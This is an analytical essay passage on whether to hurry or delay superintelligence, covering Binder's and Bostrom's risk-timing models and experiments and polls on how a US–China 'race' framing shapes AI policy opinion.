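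The third premise, that help will come in time, looks the weakest at present. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Energy companies told the IEA that a lack of digital skills was the biggest barrier to using more AI, and open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* describes a widening gap between growing AI infrastructure and the slower reform around it. A superintelligent system might design a cheap fusion reactor in 2031, but companies would still have to license, finance and build thousands of reactors.

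Schmidt also presents betting on AI and constraining it as alternatives, but it is possible to do both. Under the proposals in the Project Syndicate commentary, owners of large data centres would disclose their emissions by location and pay a targeted tax on them. Neither measure would stop an engineer from using AI to run a grid more efficiently. The IEA's savings come mostly from wider use of AI that already exists, so reaching AGI a year sooner would do little to speed them up.

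### State risk and transition risk

Hurrying would give developers less time to make AI safe, which may be its largest drawback, and the electricity figures don't account for it. People who want to hurry reply that waiting is dangerous too, because the world faces nuclear war, pandemics and climate change in the meantime.

These dangers are of two kinds. A *state risk* accumulates for as long as a vulnerable situation lasts. A *transition risk* (Bostrom calls it step risk) arises once, when people move from one situation to another. A family living below an unstable slope in winter faces both. Each week at home adds to the chance that a landslide will bury the house, but the only road out is icy, and the family will have to drive it once. If the ice is melting, it makes sense to wait for a while. How long depends on how unstable the slope is and how quickly the road is improving.

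Superintelligence might remove other dangers to humanity, but launching it could itself be fatal. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises a minimal model of this trade-off that Binder published in 2021. In Binder's model, other dangers kill everyone at a yearly rate λ (lambda). The chance that AI would be fatal if someone launched it now is *q*, and safety research makes *q* fall at a yearly rate *r*. With *r* at 10%, a *q* of 10% falls to about 9% after a year. The model assumes that a successful launch ends all the other dangers, that a failed one kills everyone, and that the only aim is survival.

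Humanity must first last until the launch and then get through it. If the launch comes after *t* years, the chance of doing both is

e^(−λ*t*) × (1 − *q*)

where *q* is the risk at the time of launch. Suppose we consider waiting one more year. Another danger might kill everyone first, which lowers the chance of survival by about λ × (1 − *q*). The factor 1 − *q* is there because an early death changes the outcome only if the AI would have worked. Research during the year raises the chance of survival by about *r* × *q*. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain is bigger than the loss, and the two are equal when

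*q* = λ / (λ + *r*).

In all three cases in the table, *r* is 10% and the starting risk from AI is 10%, so an immediate launch would give humanity a 90% chance of survival.

| Yearly risk from other dangers (λ) | Launch when AI's risk has fallen to | Wait | Chance of survival after waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 9% | About 1 year | 90% |
| 0.1% | About 1% | About 23 years | 97% |
| 0.001% | About 0.01% | About 69 years | 99.9% |

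The bottom row uses Ord's estimate for climate change, a chance of 1 in 1,000 over a century, or about 0.001% a year. In the first year of waiting, research lowers the risk from AI by nearly one percentage point, while climate change adds about a thousandth of a point. Even if the true risk is three times Ord's estimate, the best wait is still 58 years. The risk of extinction from climate change therefore gives almost no reason to hurry AI.

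The case for hurrying requires a much larger λ, and most of it has to come from other dangers. The top row corresponds to a 63% chance that something other than AI will kill everyone within a century. Governments can also lower λ without AI, by preparing for pandemics or cutting emissions. If they halved it from 0.1% to 0.05%, the best wait would grow from 23 years to 30, leaving more time to make AI safe.

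The best wait is longer when *r* is moderate than when it is very high or very low. With λ at 0.1%, the best wait is 23 years if safety improves by 10% a year, about 8 years if it improves by 50%, and about 10 years if it improves by only 1%. Fast research soon makes AI safe enough to launch, while very slow research reduces the risk too little to justify a longer wait. In the slow case, humanity launches AI with its risk still at 9%.

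An older calculation by the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy finds less difference between hurrying and waiting. *Differential technological development* uses a survey of people at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, including 5 percentage points from AI. Spread evenly from 2015 to 2100, the other 14 points come to about 0.16 points a year. If another 20 years of research would halve the risk from AI, each year of delay lowers it by 0.125 points on average, slightly less than the other dangers add, so hurrying is a little safer. But if the risk from AI falls by the same proportion every year, the early years of research reduce it more than the later ones, and it is best to wait about three years. Open Philanthropy concludes that the overall effect of speeding up AI is unclear, and has little confidence in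 the survey's estimates.

### When the rule gives a different answer

The case for hurrying is stronger if we count collapse as well as extinction. Suppose climate change has a 10% chance of causing a collapse within a century, or roughly 0.1% a year. This invented figure is a hundred times Ord's figure for existential catastrophe from climate change. If a collapse were as bad as extinction, the best wait would be 23 years. If it were a tenth as bad, λ would effectively be 0.01%, and the best wait would be about 46 years. In either case, climate change is not a reason to launch now. We would also have to count the chance that AI causes a collapse without killing everyone, and this would raise *q*.

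The rule also assumes that λ stays constant, whereas climate damage will probably be worse in 2080 than in 2030. If most of a risk comes later, that is a reason to be patient at first. A tipping point that AI could help prevent but couldn't reverse is an exception, because the help would have to arrive before the change became permanent. The best wait might then be shorter than the rule suggests, but only if AI really could prevent the tipping and nothing less dangerous could.

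Superintelligence may also leave some dangers in place. Open Philanthropy suggests that it might greatly reduce the threat from biological weapons but do less about nuclear ones. If AI would remove only a fraction of the other risk, only that fraction is a reason to hurry. If the other risk totals 0.1% a year and AI would remove half of it, the rule uses 0.05%, and the wait again grows to 30 years. This correction could be large for climate risk, since even a superintelligence might have trouble cooling the oceans quickly or refreezing an ice sheet.

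The case for speed is much stronger if safety improves only through building AI. In that case, *r* would be zero during a complete halt, so the halt would use up time without making AI any safer. Taken literally, the formula would then favor launching at any risk below 100%. But this conclusion depends on treating building and launching as the same act. A developer can build a powerful system, study it in isolation, and keep it away from the public and from important machines until the tests are good enough. If most safety research needs powerful systems to study, that justifies building them with care but does not yet justify deploying them.

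The rule is framed for humanity as a whole, but governments make decisions for themselves. Suppose humanity's risk from other dangers is 0.1% a year, while one government thinks it has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed by an enemy. That government could accept a 9% risk from AI, although the limit for humanity is 1%. It might be acting rationally and still expose everyone else to nine times the risk that suits them, even before it worries about rivals who cut corners. A new safety technique could make things worse if it led such a government to launch at once, when other states might otherwise have persuaded it to wait.

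### Bostrom's surgery

Binder's model counts only extinction, whereas Bostrom's paper counts the deaths of individuals, which makes the case for hurrying far stronger. About 170,000 people die every day of ageing, disease and other causes, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths. He compares building it to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, who might die on the operating table but will eventually die of the disease without the operation. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe.

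The paper takes what philosophers call a person-affecting perspective, which here means that only people now alive count. This is a surprising choice for Bostrom, whose earlier work is a large part of why people worry about extinction as the loss of an enormous future. The paper leaves considering that loss, from what it calls the impersonal perspective, for later. It also sets aside matters it calls "arcane", such as digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation.

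Its first model compares an immediate launch with never launching. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. A launch with a chance *x* of killing everyone therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, and would be 33% if AI added only 20 years to each life.

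Few people would choose between launching today and never, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait. With safety improving by 10% a year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results:

| Risk from AI at the start | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 20% | 8 months |
| 50% | 9.4 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years |

Binder's rule helps to explain this impatience. An average of 40 years left corresponds to a one in forty, or 2.5%, chance of dying each year. With λ set to 2.5%, the rule is to launch when AI's risk has fallen to 20%, and Bostrom's slightly different formula gives about 19%. If AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone, it would therefore be best to launch at once under Bostrom's model, but to wait 23 years under Binder's if the chance of extinction from other causes were 0.1% a year. The models differ mainly because Bostrom counts every death from old age as part of the danger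 of waiting.

That danger is smaller than the model assumes, at least at first. If one in forty people now alive died each year, about 200 million would die in the first year. The actual number is about 62 million (170,000 a day), or roughly 0.8% of the population, because most people still have decades to live. With λ at 0.8%, Binder's rule gives a threshold of about 7%, and the best wait from a starting risk of 20% grows from months to about ten years. The wait would be somewhat shorter in practice, because the people alive today would die at a higher rate as they aged. Bostrom's qualitative point still holds, but "launch soon" becomes "launch within a decade or so".

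The results also depend on how much people value the distant future. Suppose the starting risk is 50% and safety improves by only 1% a year. If a year of life in the year 3000 is worth as much as a year now, the best plan is to launch immediately. If future years lose 3% of their value annually, as in many economic calculations, the best plan is to wait 29 years. A person might reasonably hold either view, and a government using this model would have to choose one for everybody.

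### Hurrying to AGI, then pausing

Bostrom's practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of AGI, then pause before deploying it fully. Researchers can learn more from that system than from its weaker predecessors, and it can help with the research. Bostrom therefore assumes that safety improves very quickly for the first few months after AGI becomes possible, fairly quickly for another year, and more slowly after that.

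*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* works through eight scenarios of this kind. For a starting risk of 20%, the best pause ranges from none to about sixteen months. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and safety improves by 5% a year until it arrives. If developers could skip those five years, the best plan would be to do so, pause for sixteen months, and then launch. The pause would lower the chance of killing everyone from 20% to about 10%.

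The case for pausing at the end is more convincing than the case for hurrying at the beginning, because almost any view of AI risk supports testing a dangerous system before releasing it. Hurrying helps only if, once AGI exists, safety research speeds up as much as Bostrom assumes, and he gives no measurements of these rates. Hurrying may also make the pause harder to carry out if it brings several companies to AGI at almost the same time.

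If tests can reveal how dangerous a system is, letting the results determine the launch date is better than fixing a pause in advance. When Bostrom adds imperfect tests to the model, developers launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing doubles the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from about 15% to under 12%. In another, testing shortens the average wait by two years. The benefit depends on developers being willing to act on bad results, as OpenAI was with GPT-6.1 Astra.

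### Objections to Bostrom

The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the accelerationism in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances. He accuses Bostrom of writing a deniability clause, since Bostrom can tell anyone who objects to the apparent advice that it only follows from one perspective. This is partly unfair, because Bostrom put the restriction to existing people in the subtitle. Häggström's other criticism, that Bostrom is responsible for choosing which perspective to publish first, is harder to answer. In a footnote, Bostrom cites his own 2003 finding that very long delays can be best from the impersonal perspective if they lower existential risk. A reader who cares about future generations could finish the paper with the wrong idea of what Bostrom's work as a whole implies.

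Häggström's second objection is that most people don't want what the model assumes they want. He thinks most would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. Many also care about grandchildren who don't exist yet. Bostrom discusses people's concern for one another, but only among those already alive, and suggests that the old caring for the young and the young caring for the old may roughly cancel out.

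The most serious gap Häggström finds in the paper is that it never mentions consent. Patients choose surgery for themselves, but a company that launches superintelligence operates on everyone, including people who have refused. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, though he doesn't demand unanimity, which would amount to a ban. The paper's discussion of who gains also suggests a vote would be divided, because old, sick or poor people have more to gain from an early launch, while young and comfortable people have more to lose.

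The surgery comparison is also flawed because a patient who dies can leave children behind, whereas a failed launch would kill everyone. Consider a drug that would kill 97% of humanity at once and give the rest 1,400 years. By the first model's arithmetic, the drug would be just worth using, since 3% of 1,400 years is an average of 42 years per person. Almost everyone would call that monstrous, yet the drug would leave survivors who could have children, and a failed launch would not. Bostrom doesn't claim that such a risk would be acceptable. The first model shows only that average life expectancy would rise, and the later models add some of what it leaves out.

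Bostrom doesn't recommend any particular policy in the paper, and he warns that nobody can directly set the date of superintelligence. In the version on his website, he calls it "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, but in the version on a discussion forum he calls this "plausible". "Plausible" fits the models better, because their results change so much with the assumptions.

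Many of Bostrom's caveats concern ways a pause could go wrong. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people unwilling to stop later, when it would matter more. One that exempts national security could push AI research into military programmes. If companies keep improving chips and algorithms during a pause, AI may advance explosively once the pause ends. A temporary pause could also become a permanent ban, or require so much enforcement that governments become more authoritarian. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are, and several of them are also reasons to design a pause well.

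Bostrom thinks one of the more attractive ways to pause is for the leading developer to use up its lead, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that any current lead is only a few months, so the sixteen-month pause that some of his scenarios call for would require competitors to stop as well.

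## Testing whether a race framing changes what people want done

Bostrom's comparison with surgery may lead readers to tolerate more risk than a comparison with Russian roulette would, whether or not they accept his arithmetic. People who call AI development a race presumably hope the word will have a similar effect. If a survey finds that people who talk of a race also want fewer rules, that isn't enough to show that the word influenced them, because they may have wanted fewer rules already.

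A framing experiment avoids this problem. Researchers write several versions of a text that report the same facts in different frames, then randomly assign each participant one version to read. With enough participants, the groups will be similar in age, politics and everything else, so the only important difference between them is the text. Everyone then answers the same questions about what the government should do. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference.

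### Crime as a beast or a virus

The psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2011. Participants read a short report about rising crime in a fictional city. Some read that crime was a beast ravaging the city and others that it was a virus, but the crime statistics were the same. In one version of the experiment, 71% of those who read about a beast wanted tougher enforcement, compared with 54% of those who read about a virus. When asked what had influenced them, most participants cited the statistics and hardly anyone mentioned the metaphor.

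Gerard Steen and two colleagues tried to confirm the result in 2014 with four experiments. They added a version without a metaphor, and in two of the experiments they also asked people for their views before they read anything. Reading about crime made people more supportive of enforcement, but the metaphor made no difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion about the policies on offer had shifted since their first study, and they found the effect again after revising the method. The dispute suggests that the effect is fragile, since it can appear or vanish depending on which answers people can choose from.

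*The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) reviews three analyses that each pool many experiments to get a steadier estimate. All three found that metaphors persuade slightly better than literal language. In the two general analyses, the correlation between reading a metaphor and agreeing with its message was 0.07 and 0.09, so the metaphor accounted for less than 1% of the variation in people's answers. The third covered political metaphors and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a typical reader of the metaphor would lean further in its direction than about 54% of the people who read plain language, compared with 50% if the metaphor had no effect.

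One of the analyses found a much higher correlation, 0.42, when a text used a single fresh metaphor early on to describe something familiar, but "the AI race" is no longer fresh. Metaphors also have more effect when the answer options use the same imagery. In one experiment, participants read about deadlock in Congress as either a battle or a piece of theatre, then chose between two remedies. The remedy that fitted the metaphor had an advantage of 13.4 percentage points when it used the same imagery ("bring a truce to the war") and 7.8 points when it used plain words. So a poll that describes AI as a race and then asks whether America should win it will probably find more support than one that asks about research budgets.

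### A war or a race against climate change

One experiment has tested the word "race" directly, though about climate change rather than AI. In *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change*, Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017) asked people to read a short article that described American efforts to cut carbon emissions as a war against climate change, a race against it, or a response to the issue of climate change. According to The Conversation, about 3,000 Americans took part online, and the war article said that the country was seeking to "combat" excessive energy use, while the race article used "go after". The researchers also set the deadline at either 2025 or 2115, which made six versions.

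People who read the article with the war metaphor saw more urgency and risk than those who read the one with the race metaphor, and were more willing to change their own behaviour. Those who read the neutral article tended to fall in between. The pattern was the same whether the goal was a few years or a century away.

Although a race is about speed, the race metaphor did no better than plain language at making people feel hurried, and perhaps a little worse. The researchers suggest that war brings to mind death, struggle and the consequences of defeat. Losing a race is usually harmless by comparison, which may explain the result. With roughly a thousand readers for each metaphor, an experiment can usually detect a difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation, so even a reliable difference may be small.

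The war article also differed from the neutral one in more than its metaphor. *The climate battle in America* (Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz, 2025) reprints both articles. The war article replaces the "use" of natural resources with their "destruction", and an "important issue" with a "deadly battle". Some of the extra urgency may have come from these frightening words, which a writer could also use in an article about a race.

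Gaele and colleagues then ran a smaller test of their own with 126 people, half of them liberal Democrats and half conservative Republicans. Each read either a war text or a neutral one and answered questions about climate action before and after. On a scale from 7 to 42, average support for action rose from 28.9 to 29.6 among those who read the war text and fell from 29.4 to 29.2 among those who read the neutral one. The war text frightened Republicans more than it did Democrats, but only Democrats' support for action clearly increased.

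This is weak evidence for the power of the metaphor. The rise is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The researchers also made the war text more alarming, with extra exclamation marks and a reference to keeping "the enemy" away, and kept a target date in it that they removed from the neutral text. They did not test a race version. Two other experiments on climate metaphors, one of them with 310 participants, found no significant effect of the wording. An earlier review, *War metaphors in public discourse* (Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau, 2018), concluded that the effects of war metaphors depend heavily on context and that blanket verdicts on them are misguided.

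A race against climate change has no human opponent and is closest to a race between danger and remedy. The finding that it feels less urgent than a war is therefore weak evidence about how urgent a race against China would feel. China is a nuclear power, and many people already think of the contest with it as partly military.

### An experiment on the US–China arms race

The political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe came closer to the debate about rivals in a survey of 2,000 American adults published in 2019. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of their report, describes the experiment. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were spending billions of dollars on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. About a quarter of the participants read nothing else.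 Each of the others also read one of three messages:

- The nationalist message argued that the government should invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo that compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
- The war-risk message warned that the two countries might rush to deploy military AI that they could not fully understand or control. It ended with Elon Musk's warning that competition over AI was the likeliest cause of a third world war.
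- The common-humanity message gave the same warning but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, or could do good if people managed it properly.

Participants then said how far they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might worsen the arms race. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. Appendix B of the report contains the full questionnaire and the answers.

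| Message | Agreed with more military AI | Disagreed with more military AI | Agreed with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 49% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% |
| War risk | 46% | 20% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% |

The nationalist message was meant to increase support for military AI, but it did not. The only clear effect Zhang and Dafoe found was that the war-risk message reduced agreement with military investment "by 27%".

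The 27% seems to describe a fall in the average score, not in the share of people who agreed, which fell by only three percentage points. Answers ran from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement, and among people who gave an opinion the average fell from about 0.62 to 0.43, or 31%. Counting each "I don't know" as an average answer brings the fall to 27%, which is probably how Zhang and Dafoe calculated it. The percentage is large because the average was close to zero to begin with. The change was about 0.2 points on a scale that spans four points, or roughly 0.16 standard deviations, which is about the size one would expect from the research on metaphors.

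There are also two reasons to doubt that the warning about war caused even this much. First, the war-risk and common-humanity messages had the same first paragraph, including the part about accidents with nuclear weapons, and differed only in the closing quotation. If the danger of an arms race had changed people's minds, both messages should have worked. Musk's quotation may have been more effective because he blamed competition between countries, or Hawking's hopeful ending may have cancelled the warning. Second, the result could have been luck. Three messages and two policies make six comparisons, and even if none of the messages had any effect, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one comparison would pass the usual test of significance.

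Many participants saw no conflict between building up military AI and cooperating with China. Opinions on the two policies were almost unrelated (the correlation was −0.05), and some people wanted both. The negative correlation was slightly stronger, at −0.12, among those who read the war-risk message (Appendix C). Zhang and Dafoe conclude that anyone who wants to warn the public about an arms race needs to explain that military investment may make cooperation harder.

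The biggest limitation is that every group, including the one that read no message, had just learned that an arms race was beginning. The experiment could therefore measure only the effect of adding an argument to a story about a race, not the effect of the story itself. The nationalist message may have failed because the opening had already changed readers' views, or because no message of that kind would have worked.

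To find out, researchers would need another group that read about the same spending by the same two countries without any mention of a race. Even this comparison would be hard to interpret. Flusberg and colleagues argue that framing effects are mostly a sensible response to messages that convey different information. Someone who reads that China is in a race may reasonably infer that China is trying to reach some goal first, which is quite possibly false. A fair test of the word "race" would have to give both groups the same evidence about Chinese intentions, so that the word added only its associations.

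There still seems to be no published experiment testing whether a race framing changes what people want done about AI. The most relevant recent study, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), surveyed people in seven countries and randomly varied the features of proposed regulations to see which ones made a proposal more popular. It didn't vary whether people read about a race. It found that support for regulating AI was higher in the two supposed rivals, China and the United States, and in Britain than in Germany, Brazil, South Africa or India.

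### Whether fear of one danger crowds out another

Framing two dangers as a race could affect opinion in a different way. If people can only worry about so much, persuading them that AI will cause a disaster before climate change does may make them care less about the climate. Critics of extinction warnings have made a similar complaint within AI policy, that talk of a distant apocalypse distracts from biased algorithms and lost jobs.

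Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from AI's present harms. In three experiments, about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. According to the University of Zurich's summary, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe but did not reduce their worry about present harms, which remained greater than their worry about future ones.

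This is good evidence against the complaint as it applies to readers' feelings. It is much weaker evidence about AI and climate change, because both kinds of harm in the experiment came from AI. Someone who reads that AI could kill everyone may decide that AI is dangerous in general and become warier of biased hiring software too. It is less obvious how fear of AI would increase concern about the climate, except by drawing attention to the electricity that data centres use.

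The "finite pool of worry" is the idea, associated with the psychologist Elke Weber, that people have a limited capacity for worry, so a new threat pushes out older ones. The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test whether this happens with climate change. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020, and found little sign that they had become less concerned about climate change. Respondents also rated it a bigger threat than the virus. In 2023 Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues reported that worry about the climate had held up during the pandemic but attention to it had fallen.

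People can worry about AI and climate change at the same time, but newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time. If AI does crowd out climate change, the effect would probably show up in news coverage, budgets and legislative calendars before it showed up in survey answers about worry.

The evidence about money and official attention is thin, and it also mostly concerns different kinds of harm from AI. After prominent warnings about extinction in the spring of 2023, the British government's AI summit that November devoted three of its four discussions of risk to extreme dangers. But in August of that year, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so the decisions behind this one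 may predate the warnings. Still, the grant makes it unlikely that funding for work on present harms collapsed immediately.

Zhang and Dafoe's survey also asked about fifteen global risks, including AI and climate change. On average, participants put the likelihood of harmful consequences from AI at 45% and of a failure to address climate change at 56%, and they expected the two to have about the same impact. These ratings do not show whether concern about one reduces concern about the other. Researchers could test this directly by showing half the participants a chart like the one in the forum essay, with AGI arriving before the worst tipping points, and asking everyone to divide a fixed sum between AI safety and climate work. They could also ask participants how much they cared about each, to learn whether any shift in money toward AI safety reflected less concern about the climate or only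 a different view of what was urgent.

### What polls on the AI race ask

Politicians cite polls more often than experiments. A poll records people's answers at one moment, and its wording is itself a frame. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that the public, like the White House, sees AI as a contest that America must win. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) uses other questions from the same survey of 2,000 adults and finds strong support for oversight and international partnerships. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) describes a survey of 3,488 adults. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a Change Research poll that asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between safety and speed.

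| Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | How important is it, from 0 to 10, that the US leads the world in AI? | 72% gave 6 or more, and 37% gave 10 |
| Sargent and colleagues, same survey | How important is it that a responsible entity monitors and oversees the most capable AI? | 78% gave 6 or more, and 48% gave 10 |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | How important is it that the US leads the world in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
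| Swartz, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if China may take the lead? | A majority chose stricter rules |

RAND's 72% and Pew's 43% probably differ because they count different answers, not because enthusiasm for American leadership collapsed within about a year. RAND's figure includes everyone above the middle of the scale, while Pew's leaves out people who called leadership "somewhat" important. Adding them brings Pew's figure to 77%.

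RAND concludes that the public appears to agree that winning the race should be a top national priority. Its question can't support that conclusion, because respondents didn't have to give anything up, and people usually call everything important when they can. In the same survey, more respondents gave the top rating to oversight than to leadership. Zhang and Dafoe found something similar when they asked about thirteen problems with AI, from data privacy to an arms race with China. The average importance of each problem was between 2.47 and 2.62 on a scale from 0 to 3.

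The oversight question is also slanted, since few people would object to having a "responsible entity" monitor an AI system for safety. But when Sargent and colleagues asked respondents whom they would trust most to manage such systems, the most common single answer was "none of the above". More than half of those who did choose some form of management preferred a multinational or a public-private partnership. Many people who wanted America to lead were evidently willing to let other countries share control, which is hard to reconcile with a race that only one side can win.

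Change Research's question is more useful for setting priorities because it includes a tradeoff, though a vague one. A voter who accepts that China might take the lead may be picturing a slightly better Chinese chatbot, and might answer differently if the question mentioned missile defences. These voters also still cared about the competition. In the firm's March 2025 survey, majorities wanted stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive, but also wanted to keep America's lead and slow down China's progress.

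*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a poll in which more people supported safeguards and copyright protection than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members' work AI threatens, commissioned the poll and gave it exclusively to the news site Semafor. The result is plausible because it agrees with Change Research's, but a campaign can choose which questions to ask and whether to publish the answers. The poll also measured support for each idea separately, so it doesn't show which one people would give up if they had to choose.

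In Pew's survey, 36% of Americans said China is ahead in AI and 12% said the United States is, with another third unsure. That belief in a Chinese lead may help anyone who promotes a race, although most of the experts who spoke to VandeHei said the United States is ahead on the best models. Opinions about leadership in AI also vary far more by party and age than between groups in a framing experiment. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats called leadership extremely or very important, as did 56% of people over 65 and 26% of those under 30, while Zhang and Dafoe's most effective message moved agreement by three points.

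### From readers to officials

None of these studies measured how a race framing affects policymakers. In the experiment by Gaele and colleagues, participants spent an average of about 44 seconds on the text and gave their opinions within minutes. An official may hear about the AI race every week for years, from colleagues, company lobbyists and intelligence briefings. Repetition could make the effect much larger, but officials also hear from people who reject the framing, and competing arguments often weaken one another. A small average effect on the public could still matter in a close vote, if it lasts.

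Officials also have reasons to use a frame besides being persuaded by it, such as winning elections, protecting budgets and pleasing allies. They read polls too, and an official who saw only RAND's headline might conclude that voters would punish a slowdown, while one who saw only Change Research's might expect voters to reward it. If a senator opposed regulation long before anyone mentioned an AI race and now opposes it in order to beat China, the framing has given the senator a new argument without changing the senator's position.

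## Tracing the race framing through AI policy, 2017 to 2026

Researchers usually start by counting how often a frame appears in news reports or hearings, and by recording who uses it and what they want. This is useful, but a frame can be common without changing policy. To show influence, researchers have to ask whether a particular decision would have been different without the frame. They cannot rerun the decision, but they can rule out some explanations using the order of events, private remarks, or a change of policy by a government that kept using the same language. For example, a senator's old speeches can show whether the senator opposed regulation before anyone mentioned an AI race, but not what effect the race framing had afterward.

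### Counting races in the news

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies technology and security, searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs, covering 2012 to 2019. Its researchers looked for descriptions of AI development as a race between two or more actors, which could be companies as well as governments. They included phrases such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent". They then classified each use by whether it was meant to motivate a change, explain the state of the world or criticise the frame itself.

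Articles used the race frame most often to explain, but the share using it to motivate or critique grew. Both of these uses were more common in Defense One, which mixes opinion with news, than in Reuters. The Americans most often linked with motivating uses came from the tech sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense. The number of articles using the frame grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, two years before China published the plan that set off American fears of losing an AI race.

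CSET's second, much larger study, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), searched 7.9 million articles published by 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020. The search terms came from a sample of 10,000 articles that the team had annotated earlier. An article counted as using the competition frame if it mentioned AI within 20 characters of a term such as "rivalry", "battle" or "arms race". The study compared this frame with three others.

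| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

The competition frame was nearly as common in 2020 as the other three combined. But of the 125,567 articles that mentioned AI over the whole period, only 2.6% used any of the four frames. Most of the rest were articles such as plain financial reports. The true share is probably higher, because the search's 20-character span covers only three or four words and would miss a metaphor developed over a paragraph.

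The count also includes a lot of ordinary business rivalry. Of the 1,702 uses of the competition frame, 380 appeared on PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases. Together with two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, it accounts for about 30% of the uses. In many of these, companies were probably promoting their products, not worrying about China. Imbrie and colleagues suggest that media convergence on competition could undermine cooperation on AI standards and safety testing. That is plausible, but they measured word use, not cooperation, and their data end two years before ChatGPT's release.

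### Who talks of a race

Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, analysed the metaphors different groups used in 300,000 words about AI from the European Union, Britain and the United States. Much of the sample came from committee hearings, and social media comments were used to represent the public. Technology companies consistently described a race, with a prize at the end and opponents close behind. Civil servants spoke more vaguely of a journey. Campaigners and academics used a wide range of metaphors, and war was prominent among them.

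Stone argues that this mixture helps the companies. Legislators hear officials and executives use similar language about making progress, but only the executives say what that progress is toward. When campaigners talk of war without naming a convincing enemy, the public settles on a hostile foreign state and then wants its own country's companies to win.

The first part of this claim describes who says what, though Stone's talk gives no counts for each group. The second part is a hypothesis about the public that would need to be tested by experiment. Stone expects well-chosen metaphors to shift opinion by double digits, but the pooled experiments on metaphor found much smaller effects. The same web page invites campaigners and people who brief ministers to get in touch about their messages, so Stone has a professional stake in framing being effective.

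Industry's language may be consistent because companies are disciplined, as Stone thinks, or just because they compete and say so. The race metaphor did not always serve deregulation. In Stone's main example, Amodei told a Senate committee that, "as companies race to be the first", testing and auditing should take place at regular checkpoints.

### From China's plan to the chip controls

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces how American technology companies have used the story of a race with China. One of the co-authors retold much of it for Transformer. In this account, American fears of losing the race began in 2017, when China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan set a goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030, though what Beijing meant by leadership is open to question. That year, according to a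 New Yorker report, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

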